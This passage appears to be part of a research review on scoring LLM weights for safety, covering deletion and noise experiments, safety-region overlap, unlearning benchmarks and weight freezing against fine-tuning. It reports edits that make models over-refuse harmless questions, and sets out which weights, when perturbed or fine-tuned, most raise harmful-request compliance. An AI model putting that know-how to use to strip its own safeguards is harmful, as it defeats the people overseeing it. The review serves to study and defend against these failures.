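The edits also made the model refuse more harmless questions. LLaMA-3.1-8B originally refused about 30% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless questions that look harmful. After edits based on LRP, integrated gradients or their consensus, it refused 57 to 88%. It refused at most 8% of the matching harmless prompts in nearly every case, so those prompts were evidently too easy to reveal the problem. B-TAP had much the same side effect on questions about personal finance.

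Accuracy on school mathematics was 51% before editing. The edits for hate and crime lowered it by 22 to 34 percentage points, and LRP's edits for medical and legal requests lowered it to zero. Random deletions chosen for hate and crime lowered it by 43 to 50 points, more than the scored edits for those categories did, so much of the loss seems to come from removing whole rows, whatever their role in refusals.

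It is also unclear whether the edits taught the models more than the wording of refusals. The method chose rows by the opening words of refusals, and the classifier that counted refusals also responds to such wording. Eswar and colleagues answer that the effect carried over to SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests, where the edited models refused 76 to 98% of requests about hate and crime. But after random deletions the model refused 78% and 84% of the same requests, about as many as after the edits by integrated gradients (80% and 76%), so the SorryBench result does not settle the question.

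### Adding noise instead of deleting

Qi and colleagues ask a different question, which is how much a model's safety changes when its weights move by a typical amount. They first define the safety of a model with weights $\theta$ as

$$\mathcal S(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[s(y)],$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is the model's own answer, and $s(y)$ is the probability, according to a separate judge model, that the answer is safe. The Expected Safety Impact of a weight is then

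$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i)=\left|\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal S}{\partial\theta_i}\right| .$$

The gradient gives the change in safety per unit of change in the weight, and the standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$ represents how far the weight is likely to move. SNIP uses the weight's magnitude instead of $\sigma(\theta_i)$, as if every weight moved in proportion to its size.

A single weight in a finished model has only one value, so the standard deviation $\sigma$ must be calculated over a group of weights, presumably those in the same matrix or layer. Qi and colleagues don't specify the group. If it is the matrix, $\sigma$ is the same for every weight in it, and the ranking within a matrix depends only on the gradient.

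Choosing a word is not differentiable, so Qi and colleagues replace each word the model chooses with a smooth mixture of words that puts nearly all its weight on one. They then pass the mixture to the judge and compute gradients back through both models. The choice of judge made little difference on Llama3-8B, where the results with two different judges differed by less than half a percentage point.

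The scores were tested by adding random Gaussian noise to the highest-ranked weights and measuring how often harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded. A request counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the top mark on a five-point scale, which meant full compliance. The table gives success rates as percentages, with noise added to 1% of the weights.

| Model | No noise | Random | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
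|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-it | 15.3 | 15.6 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B-it | 16.2 | 16.9 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-it | 13.0 | 13.4 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-it | 19.5 | 20.1 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-base | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-it | 20.1 | 21.2 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-it | 3.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
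| Qwen3-235B-A22B-it | 9.1 | 9.4 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 33.1 |

Wanda scores evidently carry some signal. In every model, adding noise to the top-ranked weights increased full compliance more than adding noise to random weights, by 11 percentage points on average. General damage cannot explain this difference, because a model that produces nonsense does not fully comply with any request.

The signal may still have little to do with safety in particular. Noise of size $n$ on weight $W_{ij}$ changes its layer's output by $|n|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$, and Wanda favours weights with large inputs. Noise on its top-ranked weights therefore disturbs the model more than noise on average weights, whether or not those weights matter for safety. Qi and colleagues drew their random weights from the whole model without matching layers, magnitudes or inputs. Using random weights with equally large inputs as a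 control would show how much of the 11 points remains.

### Why does the gradient help SNIP so little?

SNIP beat Wanda in all eight models, but by only 2.2 points on average, and on one model Wanda was slightly ahead when the noise covered 3% or 5% of the weights. Wei and colleagues had also found the two close. The small gap is surprising if Wanda's main fault is leaving out everything downstream, which SNIP includes.

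ESI beat SNIP by 17.7 points on average, eight times SNIP's lead over Wanda. The likely reason is that SNIP's gradient measured the wrong quantity. Qi and colleagues computed it from the loss on a safe response, which depends on grammar and vocabulary as well as on the decision to refuse. The ESI gradient comes from the judge's verdict on the model's own response.

ESI differs from SNIP in other ways. It uses $\sigma$ in place of the weight's magnitude, and it takes the absolute value after averaging over prompts, so effects cancel if they help safety on one prompt and harm it on another. The study does not test these differences separately. However, it includes a score called GMT, which uses the size of the loss gradient without scaling it by the weight, and SNIP beat GMT by only 4.0 points on average. Scaling the gradient differently therefore made a modest difference in that comparison.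 This suggests, but does not prove, that most of ESI's lead comes from its target.

The clearest case is the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, which has had no explicit safety training. Wanda and SNIP exceeded random choice by 0.3 and 0.9 points, while ESI exceeded it by 23.4. Changing weights could therefore still make the model much less safe, but the two older scores did not identify the weights that mattered. But a base model has not been trained to refuse, so the loss on a prescribed safe answer may mostly reflect how well the model predicts unfamiliar text.

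### A score for one edit can mislead another

The noise test also favours ESI by design. Suppose each selected weight receives independent noise with standard deviation $s_i$, and let $g_i=\partial\mathcal S/\partial\theta_i$. To first order, safety changes by $\sum_i n_i g_i$, where $n_i$ is the noise on weight $i$. The variance of this change is

$$\sum_i s_i^2 g_i^2 .$$

If the noise is proportional to $\sigma(\theta_i)$, the variance is proportional to the sum of the squared ESI scores, so no other selection of the same size has a larger variance than the top-scored weights. Qi and colleagues do not state how large the noise was or whether it varied between weights. If it was the same for every weight, ranking by $|g_i|$ alone would be best to first order.

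Deleting a weight, unlike adding noise to it, changes safety by $-\theta_i g_i$ to first order, which is the negative of the signed score. Suppose two weights have the same $\sigma$, gradients of 2 and 1, and values of 0.01 and 0.5. ESI ranks the first higher, but deleting it changes safety by 0.02, while deleting the second changes it by 0.5. The noise test therefore doesn't show that ESI would choose well for deletion. The test is more relevant to Qi and colleagues, who use the score to choose which weights to fine-tune and which to freeze.

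Even for noise, ESI's formula can locate sensitive weights but doesn't explain why changing them consistently makes models less safe. Noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so its first-order effect on safety averages zero, and about half of all draws should make a model safer. Yet attack success rose with ESI's selections in every model and at every share of weights tested. Higher-order effects must cause this consistent rise, perhaps because alignment has left safety near a peak, where most changes to the weights reduce it.

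### Measuring heads and pruning weights

*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the formula with a direct measurement. Its method, Causal Attribution Pruning, switches off one attention head at a time and records how much the loss rises on problems in mathematics, science and common sense. It takes the median over three sets of problems because switching off a head occasionally causes a huge loss on a few examples. It then rescales the results to factors between 1 and 10, scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by its head's factor, and deletes the lowest-scored weights across the model.

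Sheth and colleagues calibrated Wanda on the same problems as their own method. When they removed 10% or 20% of the weights from two models, their method gave higher accuracy in 9 of 12 comparisons. The largest difference was on science questions, where Llama-3-8B with 20% of its weights removed scored 70.8% with their method and 43.9% with Wanda. Wanda gave lower perplexity on ordinary text in every comparison. One would expect this pattern if measuring the loss on reasoning protects reasoning in particular.

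The individual scores are too erratic to support much more than that, because removing fewer weights sometimes lowered accuracy more. Llama scored 59.5% on school mathematics after Wanda removed 10% of its weights, and 72.1% after Wanda removed 20%. On the science questions, Mistral-7B scored about 34% after either method removed 10% of its weights, but 52.6% after the new method removed 50%. Only the last line of each answer was scored, and it had to follow a fixed format, so some of these swings may reflect whether a model wrote that line correctly.

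The method also edits feed-forward weights without measuring their effect. It measures only attention heads, so Sheth and colleagues give feed-forward weights the average factor of the heads in the same layer. These weights make up about four fifths of each block in Llama-3-8B. When the method removed half the weights, Llama's perplexity rose to 428, compared with 56 when using Wanda. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to the averaged factors.

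## Do the scores find where a behaviour is stored, and does that make edits better?

People who delete or freeze the highest-scoring weights usually assume that a behaviour is stored in particular weights and that the scores identify them. If they are right, much the same weights should get high scores when different harmful texts are used, and a scoring method should be able to locate information that researchers have put in a known place.

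### Ten datasets, one model

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether the selection depends on the calibration set. They argue that a "safety region" should meet three conditions: changing it affects the model's safety, changing it doesn't affect the model's other abilities, and every safety dataset leads to the same region, even when the datasets cover different kinds of harm. They say earlier work had largely checked the first two conditions but not the third.

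They examined four methods. One scores single weights by SNIP or Wanda, as Wei and colleagues did. SafeNeuron selects rows or columns of weight matrices that respond strongly to every harmful request, NLSR selects entries of low-rank adapters, and SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers. Most of the tests used ten datasets of harmful requests: the one from the method's original paper and nine random samples from another collection. They measured overlap as the number of weights selected with all ten datasets divided by the number selected with at least one, so identical selections would give an overlap of 1.

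| Method | Overlap of ten selections | Overlap without weights important for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover three or four models per method and, for SNIP and Wanda, several thresholds. SafeLayer is missing because Li and colleagues could not reproduce its published refusal counts or get the same layers from three different datasets.

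They call these overlaps low to moderate and conclude that current methods do not find a stable region. But an overlap across ten selections looks lower than it is, because a weight that drops out of just one selection no longer counts as shared. If all ten selections are the same size and have overlap $I$, the share $c$ of each selection that belongs to all ten must satisfy

$$\frac{10I}{9+I}\;\le\;c\;\le\;\frac{10I}{1+9I}.$$

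For the top 1% of SNIP scores in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap was 0.29, so between 31% and 80% of each selection was common to all ten. For Wanda, the overlap was 0.57 and the common share was between 60% and 93%. The upper limit applies if the weights not common to all ten each appear in only one selection, and the lower limit if they each appear in nine. Ten random selections of this size would almost certainly have no weight in common. Each score therefore selects many of the same weights each time, but not all of them.

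The source of the requests matters too. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, after weights important for ordinary tasks were removed, adding the last of the nine random samples lowered the overlap by only 3.3%. When Li and colleagues reversed the order so that the original dataset came last, adding it lowered the overlap by 23.7%. The selection therefore changed more between collections than between samples from the same collection, although both collections contained many kinds of harmful requests.

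### Should every dataset give the same region?

A method can fail this test and still be right. If several groups of weights can each produce a refusal, there is no single region to find, and the method may select different groups on two datasets, both of which work. Something similar happened when Eswar and colleagues selected rows with two attribution methods. The two sets of rows rarely overlapped but had similar effects on refusals. Redundancy alone doesn't make a selection unstable, since a score could rank all the redundant groups high on every dataset. But groups that contribute equally will have nearly equal scores, and if there are more of them than the cutoff allows, small differences between datasets will determine which ones are selected.

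The model may also use different weights for different harms. A correct method should then select different weights for drugs and for cybercrime, and requiring it to find one region would penalise it for doing so. Li and colleagues suggest that the relevant circuitry may depend on the input, and that other neurons may take over when an editor freezes a region.

A method can also pass the test without finding where a behaviour is stored. Ranking weights by magnitude uses no data, so it would select the same weights for all ten datasets and get the highest possible overlap, 1, even though it takes no account of whether a request is harmful. Wanda, which uses magnitude as one of its two factors, overlapped more than SNIP on every model, but SNIP did slightly better when Qi and colleagues disturbed the top-ranked weights.

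The fall in overlap after removing the weights important for ordinary tasks indicates how much of Wanda's agreement is of this kind. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a cutoff of 1% for both safety and ordinary text, Wanda's overlap fell from 0.57 to 0.31. If the ten selections together contain 100 weights, 57 of them common to all ten, the removal must take at least 38 of those 57 to bring the overlap down to 0.31. So at least two thirds of the weights Wanda selected with every dataset also rank in the top 1% on ordinary instructions. For SNIP, the same calculation gives a minimum of 39%.

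Wanda's overlap probably has another source as well. Li and colleagues paired each request with a short refusal and followed the original implementations, and Wei and colleagues' version of Wanda uses only the activations on the response. So although the ten datasets contained different requests, most of the tokens used to compute the Wanda scores must have come from variations on "I'm sorry". The requests could affect the scores only by changing how the model processed those few words.

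When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, pairs of datasets with more similar requests also had more similar selections after the generally important weights were removed. The correlation was about 0.75 for Wanda, 0.51 to 0.68 for SNIP, and 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron. The Wanda and SNIP figures come from only five datasets, which make ten pairs, and the SNIP correlation on the 7-billion-parameter model could easily be chance. Still, the results suggest that the remaining selections partly reflect the topic of the requests.

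Overlap is therefore a poor test of whether a selection is correct. A more useful test is to delete the weights selected with one dataset and measure the effect on another kind of harm, as Orgad and colleagues did with B-TAP. Li and colleagues did not measure behaviour and left its relation to overlap for future work. Whatever its cause, low overlap is a practical problem for a provider who wants to freeze weights, because they have to choose the weights before knowing which harms will matter.

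### Writing data into known weights

Agreement between selections can't show that any of them is in the right place. Neither can a comparison with another attribution method, because it only measures whether the two methods agree, as *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out. *LACUNA* avoided this problem by training models to store information in weights chosen in advance, so the correct location was known.

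Boglioni and colleagues used 1,200 profiles containing personal data about invented people. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no weight in two groups. They excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. They then continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Text about a profile updated only the weights assigned to its group, while general text updated all the weights. The models failed to memorise the profiles reliably with 1% or 2% of the weights per group, but with 5% they memorised enough of them and lost little general ability.

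Unlearning means making a trained model lose specific information while it keeps the rest. Here, the model had to forget three groups of profiles and keep three others. Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much, or in which direction, an unlearning method changed it. They then measured how precisely the method hit the right weights by the probability that a random weight from the groups to be forgotten scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. They tried several scores, including whether a change reversed the one made in training, and reported each method's highest value.

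They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit edits a few feed-forward layers that earlier causal tracing had linked to facts. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. SimNPO trains the whole model away from the answers it should forget, without localising anything. For comparison, they added an oracle, a simple method that raises the loss on answers to forget, lowers it on answers to keep, and can change only the weights where the unwanted data are stored.

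These are the results for email addresses. "Still predicted" is the percentage of tokens that the model still predicts correctly in the addresses it was meant to forget, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Method | Precision, 1B | Still predicted, 1B | Precision, 7B | Still predicted, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 0.500 | 37.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 0.500 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
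| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 0.512 | 9.8 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 0.911 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

Precision was almost the same for phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licences. The oracle's precision was high by construction, because it could change only the right weights. The more important result is that it removed the target information thoroughly and did little other damage, using a very simple training objective.

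MemFlex matched the oracle on the 7-billion-parameter model by two of these measures, although its changes were unrelated to where the email addresses were stored. But the oracle better preserved the data to be *kept*, which were personal details of another kind. After MemFlex, the correct tokens for those details still ranked first, but the probability the model gave the details had dropped to almost zero, compared with 99.9% after the oracle.

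Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten data by briefly training each model on other profiles and asking it 200 times for each of 100 forgotten details. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex left a large share recoverable, SimNPO less, and the oracle least. They conclude that precision is associated with real erasure. The results for the other fields support this less clearly. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did on phone numbers and driver's licences, even though its precision was barely above chance, and the 7-billion-parameter model edited with MemFlex leaked no phone numbers.

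Boglioni and colleagues also did not run the oracle's training objective on a random set of weights of the same size, a control that has mattered throughout the work on importance scores. Some of the oracle's success may therefore come from the objective or from changing fewer weights. The oracle also benefits from a mask that leaves out the weights holding the profiles to be kept, so it cannot overwrite them.

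### Would an importance score find them?

None of the importance scores discussed so far, including Wanda, SNIP, signed scores and Expected Safety Impact, has a result on LACUNA. The most similar method in the table is MemFlex, which uses gradients but chooses whole modules. Choosing modules cannot help here, because the random masks take about the same share of weights from every matrix. Precision was no better when Boglioni and colleagues measured it only inside the chosen components.

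Wanda's precision should be close to 0.5, whatever text one uses as the calibration set. All the weights attached to one input have the same activation norm, and the mask contains a random share of them, so the activations can't separate the weights inside the mask from those outside. Only the magnitudes could, but a classifier that Boglioni and colleagues trained to detect the effect of masked training on the weights did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.485 against 0.438).

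SNIP and the signed score also use the gradient, but they suffer from saturation. The model has memorised the data, so its loss on that data is low and most gradients will be small, quite possibly smallest in the weights that training adjusted to fit the data. Measuring from the weights before the profiles were added, instead of from zero, should help, because that baseline uses how far each weight moved. This is a prediction, but it would be easy to check because the release includes the models and the masks.

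A score with low precision could still be useful for deletion. The masks mark the weights where training stored the data, but recalling an address also requires weights that process the question and turn the stored information into text. Deleting those weights could stop the model from giving the address, even though the address would still be stored in the model. That would be good enough only if nobody trains the model again.

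LACUNA is also artificial, because ordinary training does not confine a fact to a random 5% of individual weights. Boglioni and colleagues accept that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localised.

### Does editing in the right place help?

Many researchers have defended a claim about where a behaviour is stored by editing the model there and observing that the behaviour changes. Peter Hase and others, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), object that such an experiment doesn't show whether stronger localisation goes with a more successful edit, whether the edit had to be made in that place, or whether another place would have been better. The objection applies to Antidote, which deletes weights that Huang and colleagues called responsible for harmful content.

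According to Boglioni and colleagues, that paper showed that an edit's success does not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localisation selects. They say that *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Hwiyeong Lee and others, 2025) reached the same conclusion for unlearning. This is plausible because a fact passes through many steps between the weights that store it and the word the model prints, and an edit at any of those steps can change the word.

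Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the answer depends on the kind of localisation. They distinguish methods that trace a component's effect on the output from an approach that first works out the stages of the computation. Earlier research on facts about athletes had described how some feed-forward layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the model's internal representation, and how later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that tracing effects on the output mostly finds the later components. An edit there would leave the fact in the model, where a different question might still elicit it.

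To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes, each time changing only the components that one method had selected. They kept the number of trainable parameters equal for most methods, including a random choice of components.

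All the edits targeted the same sentence, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". The difference appeared when Guo and colleagues asked for the same facts as multiple-choice questions. Models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than any others. After edits based on output tracing, classifiers trained on the early layers' activations could still identify the true sport almost perfectly.

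They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models edited by output tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers. The data include only three sports, so guessing would get about a third right. The 20% result is below that, which suggests that the false answers largely survived the retraining. But each half contained only 8 or 32 athletes.

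This is good evidence that location can matter, but only for a narrow case. The relearning result comes from one task. When the models had to forget every athlete in a sport instead, most localisations did about equally well, and on a more varied set of facts no edited model relearned enough to allow a comparison. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis and prior knowledge of how models recall facts. Applying the procedure to harmful answers would first require knowing which stages produce them.

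Attribution patching, one of the output-tracing methods that did badly, uses gradients to approximate the effect of replacing a component's activation. A signed importance score does much the same for deleting a weight. It satisfies axioms that Wanda violates, and it measures the effect on the output to first order. But because it measures that effect, it may favour weights near the end of the process, which further training can easily replace. B-TAP uses a signed score, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples brought back much of the behaviour it had removed. Guo and colleagues did not test scores for single weights, so the parallel with attribution patching is a conjecture.

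How cleanly an edit works also depends on the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia data, with different degrees of separation between biology and everything else. They controlled the separation by varying the share of training in which they directed updates from biology articles to a small set of weights. They then applied three standard unlearning methods, which used no information about this set. To forget the same amount of biology, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least separated one under two methods, and about three quarters as much under the third.

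The training both confined biology to particular weights and separated its representations, so the experiment can't show which change produced the benefit. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that other properties may also have changed. Still, the experiment shows that the same method, with the same data and no information about where biology is stored, can do a quarter as much damage on one model as on another. When a score works well on a model whose harmful behaviour is separable, the result may therefore be due mostly to the model rather than the score.

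### Freezing the important weights

For protection, the editor needs a score that measures how a model's behaviour would change if a customer's fine-tuning moved a weight, rather than how the model would behave without that weight. Two experiments on this had apparently opposite results.

Wei and colleagues froze the highest-ranked safety weights of Llama2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the rest on examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse after this fine-tuning.

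| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing two thirds of the weights more than halved the damage from fine-tuning on ten examples, but made hardly any difference with a hundred. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the frozen weights. LACUNA makes this plausible, since its models learned hundreds of profiles using only 5% of their weights at a time, and Wei and colleagues always left at least 33% unfrozen.

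Qi and colleagues froze more. Their method, Safety Preserving Adaptation, ranks the weights by Expected Safety Impact (ESI) and trains only the lowest 10%. They fine-tuned three aligned models for 1,000 steps on school mathematics, news classification or medical questions. They compared the method with training a random 10% of the weights and with RSN-Tune, an earlier method for protecting safety neurons, which they gave the same budget. These are the average increases in attack success, in percentage points, over the three models and three tasks:

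| Weights trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 10.1 | 16.3 |
| 10% chosen by RSN-Tune | 8.7 | 14.4 |
| Lowest 10% by ESI | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The loss of safety ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 points on HarmBench and from 1.7 to 2.0 on WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests to get them past a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues describe the loss as within 1%, which is roughly right for HarmBench but too low for WildJailbreak. The models learned their new tasks as well as they did with random weights, so the method did not protect safety merely by preventing them from learning.

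The larger frozen share does not explain the difference between the two studies, because the random selection also froze 90% of the weights and attack success still rose by ten points or more.

The choice of score probably explains part of it. To first order, fine-tuning changes safety by

$$\Delta\mathcal S\approx\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{trainable}} g_i\,\Delta\theta_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of safety with respect to weight $i$ and $\Delta\theta_i$ is how far the weight moves. Training only weights with small gradients keeps this sum small for as long as the gradients stay roughly as they were. SNIP ranks by the gradient times the weight's present value, which is right for deletion. If Wei and colleagues used it for freezing, as they did in most of their other experiments, they left sensitive weights free. Suppose one weight is 0.001 with a gradient of 5, and another is 1 with a gradient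 of 0.1. Their SNIP scores are 0.005 and 0.1, so the editor would freeze the second first. But if fine-tuning moves each by 0.01, the first changes safety by 0.05 and the second by only 0.001. ESI multiplies the gradient by the typical spread of the weights instead, and so would usually rank the first higher.

It is less clear whether ESI picks the right weights within each matrix. Qi and colleagues report that high-scoring weights in models of this type lie mainly in the middle layers, especially in the attention value matrices. The lowest-scoring 10% may therefore come largely from other matrices, where training any of the weights might be safe. The random selection was drawn from the whole model, so it doesn't rule this out. A layer-matched control would settle the question, as it did for rows.

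Fine-tuning also did very different amounts of damage in the two studies. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning without protection left a model that refused only 6% of harmful requests. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, training randomly chosen weights on narrow tasks raised attack success on HarmBench by about ten points, so there was far less damage to prevent. Qi and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the model fully complied, a stricter standard than Wei and colleagues used. The models differed too, as Wei and colleagues tested an early Llama 2, while Qi and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

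Other results on freezing are also mixed. Li and colleagues cite the original SafeLayer and SafeNeuron papers, both from 2025, in which freezing the selected parts did preserve safety.

Qi and colleagues did not fine-tune on harmful examples, or on general instructions like those that defeated the earlier defence. Such data would directly train the model not to refuse, and the small gradients of the trainable weights might soon grow. So there is evidence that Safety Preserving Adaptation limits accidental damage from narrow tasks, but none yet that it would stop a customer from deliberately removing refusals.
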